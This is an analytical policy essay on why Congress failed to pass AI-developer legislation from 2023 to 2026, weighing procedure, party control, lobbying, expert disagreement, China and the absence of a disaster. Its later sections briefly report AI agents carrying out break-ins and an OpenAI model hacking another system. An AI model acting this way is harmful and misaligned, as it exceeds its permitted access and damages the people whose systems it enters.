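The threshold was also higher than the computing power used to train any model in use at the time, according to the Congressional Research Service. By May 2025, one analysis had found only one model above it, Grok-3 from Musk's xAI, which was released after the order had ended. Companies still had to report plans for models above the threshold, so the requirement could have given officials early warning.

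Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending its reporting requirement. In a second order that month, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025).

### Less pressure, or more division?

Biden's order could have weakened the case for legislation by letting members of Congress tell worried voters that the government was already acting. There is some evidence for this in The Washington Times (2023), which reported four days before the signing that the Senate's AI legislation was still months away and that Schumer expected it to build on the order.

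In public, though, leading Democrats said the order made legislation more necessary. Schumer said "the only real answer is legislative" (PYMNTS's *Schumer*) and that it was up to Congress to "augment, expand, and cement" what Biden had started (Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement On President Biden’s Artificial Intelligence Executive Order*). Maria Cantwell, whose committee received more AI bills than any other in the Senate, wanted Congress to set a permanent framework (Vote Smart's *Cantwell Applauds President Biden's Executive Order on AI* (2023)). Such statements are easy to make, but members also introduced more AI bills in 2024 than in 2023.

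Trump's revocation of Biden's order is a better test of whether the order had relieved pressure on Congress. If it had, the pressure should have returned after the revocation. Instead, four months later, the House voted to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. The test is imperfect because the party that wanted to end the order had also just taken control of Congress. Still, few members seemed concerned about losing Biden's reporting rule, which suggests they hadn't been relying on it to keep the country safe.

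Other evidence also suggests that the order divided the parties. Just before Biden signed it, Schumer said that Democrats and Republicans were not in conflict over AI. On the day of the signing, NetChoice, a technology trade group, and free-market advocates criticized the order as a threat to innovation, The Washington Times (2023) reported. In March 2024 the Republican-led House Oversight Committee held a hearing called "White House Overreach on AI," at which critics objected to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act. Gerry Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, replied that when one branch of government fails to act, the vacuum almost demands action from the others. That summer the Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal the "dangerous" order and accused Biden of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI.

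When Biden issued the order, an AI Policy Institute poll found that 64% of Republicans supported it, along with 65% of independents and 78% of Democrats. The partisan fight therefore seems to have started with politicians and interest groups rather than with Republican voters.

Biden had put tests for biological weapons in the same document as measures on discrimination and workers' rights, and Carvão and colleagues single out its labor and equity sections as a source of partisan debate. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) offers a broader theory that fits this account. It draws on a survey of 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and a study of how Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed AI laws. Legislators found it fairly easy to cooperate while AI was new and the proposals were mild, but harder once people connected AI to subjects the parties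 already fought over or moved from studying it to restricting it.

Jacobson and colleagues' evidence all predates ChatGPT and comes only from bills that passed. Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted answered their survey. The evidence suggests how Biden's order might have divided the parties, but it can't show that it did. Cruz would probably have opposed federal AI rules even without the order.

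The parties were also not completely divided. Two conservative Republicans sponsored the bill to put the AI Safety Institute into law, and Hawley kept working with Blumenthal. The order may have done more to make particular institutions and words partisan. Carvão and colleagues found that Republicans had begun to avoid the word "safety" and preferred "guardrails."

### The 2024 election

Schumer blamed the election for the collapse of the Senate's AI bills, and Thierer thinks the new administration changed how both Congress and the companies talked about AI. When party control changes, so do the people who choose which bills and hearings go ahead. Democrats had introduced 99 of the 150 bills that Carvão and colleagues traced, so most of the bills had sponsors who lost their majority in the Senate or were already in the minority in the House.

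An election can affect negotiations before anyone takes office, because a party that expects to gain power has a reason to wait. Cruz was in this position in December 2024, as were Democrats in 2026. An article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu described the Democrats' willingness to wait on the White House's AI framework, and suggested that Republicans might make offers that year that they would never consider if they were in the minority.

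Research on the states is mixed on whether party control matters. In the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy*, the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi says that states under full Democratic control are more inclined to adopt AI policy. But according to Jacobson and colleagues, a 2024 article by Parinandi's team found that one-party control did not explain which states adopted AI laws, and that the views of individual legislators mattered more.

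Party control is a good explanation for the change in hearings after January 2025 but a much worse one for the lack of laws. Many of the proposals had support from both parties, yet Democrats ran the Senate throughout 2023 and 2024 without voting on a licensing bill. Republicans then won the House, the Senate and the presidency, which should have made their own plans easier to pass. In August 2025 Sarah Beth Jansen, a Washington adviser, thought party control had made conditions unusually favorable for Congress to act, as Kauffman reported in *Congress urged to act as AI policy crossroads nears*. But Republicans failed to pass a law overriding state AI rules that year. The following March, Hawley said of Congress's work on AI and jobs, "We haven't done anything," in Politico's *Why Washington is hamstrung on protecting workers from AI* (2026).

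Party control also does not easily explain the revival of strict proposals in 2026, because Republicans still held both chambers and the White House when it began.

### Downs's issue-attention cycle

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described a pattern that might explain the loss of momentum without reference to parties. In "Up and Down with Ecology," his essay on environmental politics, he argued that public attention to many problems passes through five stages. At first only specialists worry. Then the public becomes alarmed about the problem and confident that the government can fix it. People gradually learn how much a solution would cost and who would have to pay. Interest declines, and finally the problem gets less attention for a long period, with occasional revivals.

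The early stages match the dates quite well. AI researchers had worried for years before ChatGPT brought the subject to the public in late 2022. By June 2023, Gulf News' *Why is US Congress racing to regulate AI* was describing company leaders as "blitzing Congress" with their plans. In September, Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of the year.

The drawbacks of regulating AI became clearer at about the same time. Ossoff's questions about small models and offline computers showed that a licensing law might burden harmless researchers and still miss dangerous users. A House staff member told Carvão and colleagues that members were "almost afraid to try to push one solution," because any solution could have real consequences. The number of witnesses at AI hearings fell in 2024.

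Events then stopped following Downs's cycle, as the number of witnesses rose again in 2025 and public concern was widespread in 2026. Downs expected attention to fade most easily when a problem affected only a minority and was not inherently exciting. AI companies kept releasing products that millions of people used, so the subject had little chance to become boring. His cycle describes what happened to the idea of general rules for AI developers better than it describes attention to AI as a whole. He also observed that organizations created while interest is high tend to survive into the final stage, and the AI Safety Institute did last into the Trump administration under a new name.

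### Kingdon's policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon was more interested in why attention only occasionally produces a law. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three processes that develop largely independently: people come to see a condition as a problem the government should solve, specialists work out proposals, and politics changes with the public mood, pressure from interest groups and election results. A "policy window" is a chance for advocates to bring all three together, and it may close before they do.

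The political scientist Daniel Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, applied Kingdon's approach to 63 federal AI policy documents from 2016 to 2020. He found frequent concern about ethics but few specific policies to address it. Officials had clearer plans for research funding, security and training workers. He suggested that specific ethics policies might have been rare because some proposals were not technically feasible and others conflicted with accepted political values, but he thought the policy window was still open.

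Daniel Schiff finished his study before ChatGPT appeared, but the same gap was visible in mid-2023. The public and many senators now saw a problem, and the politics were unusually favorable, with members of both parties interested and company leaders asking for rules, but there was no proposal that Congress could vote on. Altman could not say exactly which models should need a license, and Schumer's June speech set goals for legislation without giving details (Fortune, 2023).

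By late 2023 senators had two plans, which Covington's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023) describes as separate efforts. Schumer had principles from which he hoped to develop bipartisan legislation, while Blumenthal and Hawley had specific policies. Neither plan was a bill, and Schumer said in October that there was no agreed package. The politics were also becoming less favorable. Biden's executive order had given Republicans something to oppose, and in December Cruz objected to the one part of the Blumenthal-Hawley framework that already existed as a bill.

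In late 2024 Congress finally had bills that were finished and approved by committee, but Republicans were about to take over the Senate, and the staff members whom Carvão and colleagues interviewed saw no crisis that would force an agreement. These bills dealt with testing and research, however. Supporters of licensing had no bill, and they would still have had none if the election had gone the other way.

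Kingdon's theory is easy to apply after the fact, because anyone looking back at a failed law can find something that was missing. But it is useful here because it draws attention to drafting, which the other explanations mostly leave out. In the summer of 2023, when political conditions were most favorable, no one had drafted a licensing law, so opponents did not need a committee chair, a filibuster or an election to stop one.

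By September 2026 that was no longer the main difficulty. LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that members of both parties were making proposals as concern grew about developers losing control of their models. Several bills had numerical thresholds and detailed enforcement powers, but their sponsors lacked both the support of congressional leaders and a president who would reliably sign one.

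## Explanations from lobbying, expert disagreement and competition with China

In 2025, more than two and a half times as many people lobbied the federal government on AI as in 2022. Congress passed no general law on AI developers in those years, and critics of the industry think lobbyists are a large part of the reason. Other explanations are that experts gave Congress conflicting advice, that members were afraid of losing to China, and that no disaster in 2023 or 2024 forced them to vote.

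### Counting lobbyists

Most figures on AI lobbying come from two organizations. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, counts the companies and other groups that lobby on AI. Its count rose from 158 in 2022 to 451 in 2023 (Henshall, 2024, *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*) and 648 in 2024 (TechCrunch, 2025, *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty*). Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stricter AI rules, counts individual lobbyists. Its latest report, *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), draws on disclosures filed with the House and found that AI lobbying was flat from 2020 to 2022 and then grew every year.

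| Year | Organizations lobbying on AI (OpenSecrets) | People lobbying on AI (Public Citizen) | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 158 | 1,332 | 11% |
| 2023 | 451 | 2,210 | 17% |
| 2024 | 648 | 3,101 | 24% |
| 2025 | – | 3,570 | 26% |

Like counts of AI bills, these numbers depend on the method. Public Citizen found just over 300 clients in 2022, about twice as many as OpenSecrets, probably because Public Citizen also searched for data centers and self-driving vehicles. The number of lobbyists depends on whether someone with five clients is counted once or five times. Public Citizen's earlier report, *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, found 2,136 individuals lobbying on AI in 2023 but 3,410 pairings of a lobbyist with a client.

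Lobbyists have to disclose who paid them and which subjects they raised, but not which side they took, so a company that wanted licensing and one that opposed it could file nearly identical forms. Lobbying firms also don't have to divide their fees by subject. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that outside firms earned almost $130 million in 2025 from work that included AI, but some of that money paid for lobbying on other subjects. The total also leaves out companies' own lobbyists and consultants who advise without registering. Intuit, which makes tax software, had 51 lobbyists who reported working on AI in 2025, more than Google's 45, but many of Intuit's probably spent more of their time on taxes.

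Not all of these lobbyists opposed regulation, also. Tanglis and O'Grady found that companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the lobbyist-client pairings in 2025, but some companies want rules. The Recording Industry Association of America spent more than $1 million that year, partly to protect its members' copyrights from AI developers. Anthropic spent over $3.5 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and disclosed AI safety standards among its subjects, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

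### What companies asked for in private

Henshall reported that many companies were cooperative about regulation in public but tended to ask for permissive or voluntary rules in closed meetings. Don Beyer, the Virginia Democrat who later helped write the SAFE AI Act, heard much the same in 2024. "The constant theme is don't do what the EU has done," he said in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*.

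Much of this lobbying wasn't about a particular bill. Craig Albright, the chief lobbyist for BSA, the software trade group that had welcomed Schumer's roadmap, said his team's main work was educating members of Congress, and that on AI they were "pushing on an open door." Varun Krovi, who lobbied for an affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, thought this worked because it built trust without asking a member to support or oppose anything. Safety groups used the same method with fewer people. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who leads the Future of Life Institute, compared competing with the industry to explaining something in the front row of a heavy metal concert.

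Politico's 2024 article *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described a loosely coordinated campaign by IBM, Meta, Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and others. They argued that AI was less an existential danger than a business opportunity. Politico credited the campaign with getting key lawmakers to tone down their warnings, citing the two leaders of the House task force.

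Jay Obernolte had spent months talking to IBM and its allies when he called licensing "the wrong path" in April 2024. But he had warned against hasty regulation in March 2023, so the lobbyists may only have confirmed his opinion. Ted Lieu is a better example of possible lobbying influence because he did change his mind. In 2023 he called for regulation and said the most advanced systems "freaked" him out. A year later he said being scared of frontier models was not enough, and that to legislate he "would need to know what is the threat or the harm." A lobbyist might have put that question to him, but a careful legislator would ask it anyway.

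### Fellows in Senate offices

Philanthropies worried about catastrophic risks also had influence, through the fellows they funded. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy, financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had helped to create Horizon in 2022 with nearly $3 million. Another foundation run by the couple gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

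Horizon fellows worked on AI or biosecurity for Heinrich, Rounds and Young, the three senators who ran the AI forums with Schumer. Another fellow, in Blumenthal's office, had come directly from OpenAI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would draw attention away from present harms and promote a licensing system that only the largest companies could afford. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

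Horizon said it did not select fellows for their views on long-term risk or send them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, argued that strict rules for frontier models would burden rich companies like OpenAI and Anthropic and so help smaller ones. Blumenthal's office said the senator made his own decisions, but would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan.

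Members of this network did promote licensing. In April 2023, a month before Altman testified, Jeff Alstott of the think tank RAND emailed other policy groups a detailed licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. RAND soon received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy, though it said the money had no effect on its recommendations. The network may therefore help explain why licensing came up so early.

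The fellows' influence is a poor explanation for why licensing failed. If they had been as powerful as their critics feared, we would expect the senators who employed them to have recommended a license, but the roadmap by Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young did not recommend one. The industry wasn't united behind licensing either. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in June 2023 that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners."

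### The super PACs

Campaign money became important later. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, started in August 2025 and supported light regulation and a national law overriding state ones. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The network's biggest donors included Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. By April 2026 it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

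A rival network, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the network's nonprofit arm had raised over $80 million by the end of June 2026. Anthropic gave the nonprofit millions of dollars on the condition that it not spend the money on elections, and Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. By September, AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to groups like these, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

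The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that they spent $21.3 million on his Democratic primary, out of $50.7 million on all primaries. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated Bores but did not get a nominee who opposed regulation.

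The networks were much more cautious in the general election. A few days before the vote, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Among competitive races, Leading the Future's affiliates spent the most in South Carolina, with $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline." *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) put total AI spending at $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats and reported that Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

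This money cannot explain what happened in 2023 and 2024, because the networks did not exist yet. They might have influenced the sitting Congress in 2026 by making members afraid of becoming the next target. The cryptocurrency industry's super PACs had already taken credit for defeating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, and White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say*, thinks much of their leverage came from lawmakers' fear of them. Brown won a Senate seat again in 2026, even though the industry spent $64 million to stop him.

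### Did lobbying stop a particular bill?

Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI, but they name no bill that it stopped, and their data don't include what any lobbyist asked for. ABC News reported that lawmakers and lobbyists thought the industry's campaign had succeeded, and pointed to the lack of progress on legislation. But most bills stall whether or not anyone lobbies against them, and lobbyists benefit from taking credit when a bill does.

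The best-documented lobbying case involving AI developers is probably Hawley and Blumenthal's Section 230 bill. The coalition against it included the American Civil Liberties Union as well as Chamber of Progress, whose partner companies now include OpenAI and Apple. Ted Cruz, who blocked the bill, gave his own reasons. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* reported that Nvidia lobbied heavily in 2025 and that Congress left proposed limits on chip exports out of that year's defense bill. Those limits would have restricted Nvidia's sales but put no safety duties on the companies building AI models.

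The industry also lost some of its biggest fights. It failed twice in 2025 to get Congress to override state AI laws, despite the president's support. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the Future of AI Innovation Act in 2024, but that bill also failed.

Lobbying could have mattered more at an earlier stage, by discouraging members from writing a licensing bill. Albright's "open door" and Obernolte's months of conversations are consistent with this, but disclosures are least likely to reveal this kind of influence.

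### Experts who disagreed

In 2023 Congress heard conflicting advice about whether to deal first with loss of control over AI or with the harms AI was already causing. Some people favored licenses as the remedy, others rules on particular uses, and others lawsuits.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who helped write the Biden White House's "AI Bill of Rights," told Politico that researchers fought over which problem should come first because they thought Congress would pay attention only briefly and "we get one shot." On that view, a law about biological weapons would leave no chance for a law about biased hiring.

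If these disputes had split legislators, members should have formed groups around each expert position. Something like this happened on a small scale. After hearing Alstott and others testify in September 2023, Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, spoke of "the fright that exists in my soul," while other members concentrated on deepfakes or labels. But disagreement among their witnesses didn't stop Blumenthal and Hawley from putting licensing, lawsuits and rules for high-risk uses into the same framework.

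There is better evidence that the disagreement gave members a reason to wait. Lieu wanted someone to identify the harm before he would legislate. Kennedy said the Senate was not nearly ready to write a bill. Schumer held nine forums, and the House task force spent most of 2024 studying the subject. That year, Todd Young told Politico that as people learned more about the models, they became more comfortable with the steps the government had already taken. Lieu is a Democrat, and Kennedy and Young are Republicans, which suggests that uncertainty about AI did not divide members mainly by party.

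The disagreement about remedies probably did more damage than the disagreement about extinction. Someone worried about biased hiring and someone worried about biological weapons can both support independent testing. But a license for the largest models, which could address the risk that one helps design a virus, does nothing for a tenant whom a small screening program has mistaken for somebody else. Tenant-screening rules don't address the virus risk either, so members who cared about both problems needed two laws or one very complicated law.

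But expert disagreement can't explain why modest measures failed. Almost all the witnesses wanted better testing, yet the 2024 bills to fund testing research expired. Members also began proposing strict laws again in 2026, although the experts had not settled their dispute. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was still arguing for light regulation that November in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026).

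### The race with China

Between 2023 and 2025, competition with China became an argument against a wider range of AI measures. In May 2023, Blumenthal used it against a pause, but he did not think it ruled out regulation, and four months later he proposed licensing American developers. That December, Cruz cited America's lead in investment when he objected to the Section 230 bill. In 2024, IBM, Meta and their allies told members of Congress that strict safety rules in general would give away America's lead. By mid-2025, Republicans were also using the argument against state laws, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the race with China Congress's dominant concern about AI.

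Supporters of this argument gained a vivid example in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model on many tests. DeepSeek had reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model it built R1 on. That figure left out salaries, earlier experiments and the cost of buying the chips, but it alarmed investors, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry, and a House committee held a hearing on the company that spring.

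DeepSeek almost certainly made Congress more worried about China, but it did not start the turn away from regulation. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January, the same day DeepSeek released R1, and Cruz had already been making the argument for more than a year. The growth of data centers also mattered. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), debates about national security and infrastructure had overshadowed the older fights over privacy and social media by the end of 2025.

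The release also complicated the case for licensing. R1 was free to download, so an American licensing requirement would not have stopped Americans from downloading it, and a threshold based on computing power might miss a strong model that was trained cheaply. Ossoff had raised both problems in 2023, when they were mostly hypothetical.

Supporters of safety rules reply that China regulates AI too. Since August 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many chatbots to the public, and DeepSeek still caught up. Those rules mainly control political content, so they are not a model for American law, but they show that a country can require approval before release and remain competitive. Supporters also argue that some safety measures would protect the American lead, such as better security against the theft of chips and models,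 which was Amodei's first request to the Senate in 2023.

A rule's effect on competition with China depends on what it delays. A month's wait for a license to release a model postpones sales, but the company can keep training the next one. A limit on how fast capabilities grow, like the one in the SAFE AI Act draft, delays research. If the United States is only several months ahead, such a limit could use up much of its lead unless China accepted one too. The China argument is therefore much stronger against a pause than against mandatory tests, although people who make it often don't distinguish between the two. Leach found that witnesses and senators at the Judiciary subcommittee's hearings treated strict alternatives as un-American before anyone had worked out their drawbacks.

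Legislators openly gave competition with China as a reason, which supports it as an explanation. But Hawley, one of the Senate's strongest critics of China, also wanted some of the strictest AI rules. Strict proposals also came back in 2026, even though the rivalry had not ended.

### The missing disaster

Congress often regulates a product after it kills people. In 1938, it first required drug companies to show that their medicines were safe, after a liquid antibiotic had poisoned more than 100 Americans. Marcus and Smith cited drug regulation as a model for AI in 2023, but AI had produced no comparable event. The harms that had occurred, such as fraud, false statements and a few suicides linked to chatbots, were serious for the victims but did not obviously justify requiring a license to train large models. This fits the lack of urgency that congressional staff described to Carvão and colleagues.

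Some people also came to believe that AI progress had slowed. In November 2024, several news organizations reported that OpenAI and its competitors were getting smaller gains than expected from larger models, and many users were disappointed by GPT-5 when it was released in August 2025. This belief may have made warnings about the future less persuasive, but there is little sign that it determined what Congress did. Cruz, for example, wanted America to win a race toward more powerful AI, and he would have had less reason to worry about regulation slowing progress if he thought it had already stalled.

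Events in 2026 tested the missing-disaster explanation. If the lack of visible danger had reduced interest in rules for developers, interest should have returned once AI systems did something alarming, and it did. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found more lawmakers willing to regulate AI development after Anthropic announced Mythos in April and AI agents carried out break-ins that summer.

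Lieu had said in 2024 that he needed to know the threat or the harm. He introduced the AI Kill Switch Act shortly after an OpenAI model hacked another system in July 2026. He was still a Democrat in the minority, and IBM and Meta were still lobbying. The most obvious change was that he could now name a harm. The Take It Down Act also fits this explanation, because it dealt with an injury that real people had already suffered.

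The test is imperfect because 2026 was also an election year and voters had other complaints about AI. Stan reported that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers had mattered a lot to them. A member of Congress who supported a strict AI bill that autumn might have been as concerned about electricity prices and jobs as about rogue agents.

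The incidents of 2026 also failed to produce a law. They brought back strict proposals, but these did not get past the people who controlled the congressional calendar. In September, some House Democrats asked Mike Johnson to delay the recess until the House had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, but the recess went ahead. Perhaps a worse incident would have changed the outcome.

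### Ranking the eight explanations

The table ranks these four explanations, and the four based on procedure, timing and party control, by the strength of the evidence for them, which may differ from their importance. Lobbying, for example, could have mattered more than anyone can show, because so much of it is private.

| Rank | Explanation | Strongest evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
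| 1 | The design of Congress | Only 3% of all bills became law in 2023–2024, and a few senators could block AI bills | The Senate's rules were much the same when the subject of hearings changed |
| 2 | Party control | Talks collapsed after the 2024 election, and new chairs chose different hearings | Democrats ran the Senate for two years without voting on licensing |
| 3 | No visible disaster | Strict proposals returned after the incidents of 2026 | Voters' other concerns also grew in 2026, and no law followed |
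| 4 | Deadlock over preemption and lawsuits | It helped defeat the state-law moratorium in 2025 and the bipartisan draft of June 2026 | The testing and research bills of 2024 avoided both disputes and still failed |
| 5 | Expert disagreement | Members of both parties said they did not yet know what to legislate against | Measures that most experts supported also failed |
| 6 | Competition with China | Cruz gave it as a reason for blocking a bill | Several supporters of strict rules also wanted to beat China |
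| 7 | Lobbying | Lobbying grew quickly, and companies asked for weaker rules in private | Nobody has shown that it stopped a particular bill on developers |
| 8 | Biden's decision to act alone | Republicans attacked his executive order and promised to repeal it | Congress showed little urgency to replace the order after Trump revoked it |

The top two rankings are fairly secure because the two explanations cover different outcomes. The design of Congress accounts for most of the failure to pass a law, and the change in party control accounts for most of the change in hearings. The order from third to sixth is more debatable. For 2025 and 2026 alone, the deadlock over preemption could reasonably rank above the absence of a disaster, since the deadlock helped stop actual proposals in both years. The absence of a disaster ranks higher here because it helps explain both the lack of urgency in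 2024 and the revival in 2026.

Most of these explanations can be true together. Senate procedure means that any controversial law takes a lot of time and votes to pass, and the other explanations help explain why leaders did not think AI was worth the effort. The lack of a disaster also made expert disagreement more important, because members had to choose between forecasts. Lieu no longer had to make that choice once a model had broken into someone's computers.

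Party control, competition with China and lobbying overlap too much to count as three independent causes. Companies used the China argument in their lobbying, Cruz used it to block a bill, and the 2024 election then made him a committee chair. He would probably have opposed strict rules even without lobbying, and the lobbyists would have had less success with a different chair. The belief that AI progress had slowed is harder to reconcile with fear of China, though different members could have held each view.

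The next Congress will make it easier to tell some of these causes apart. Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat supports a bill, it will still need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and Londono expects any law to need Trump's acceptance or enough votes to override his veto. If party control was the main reason strict AI bills never reached the floor, some of them should get there in 2027 even if they don't become law.
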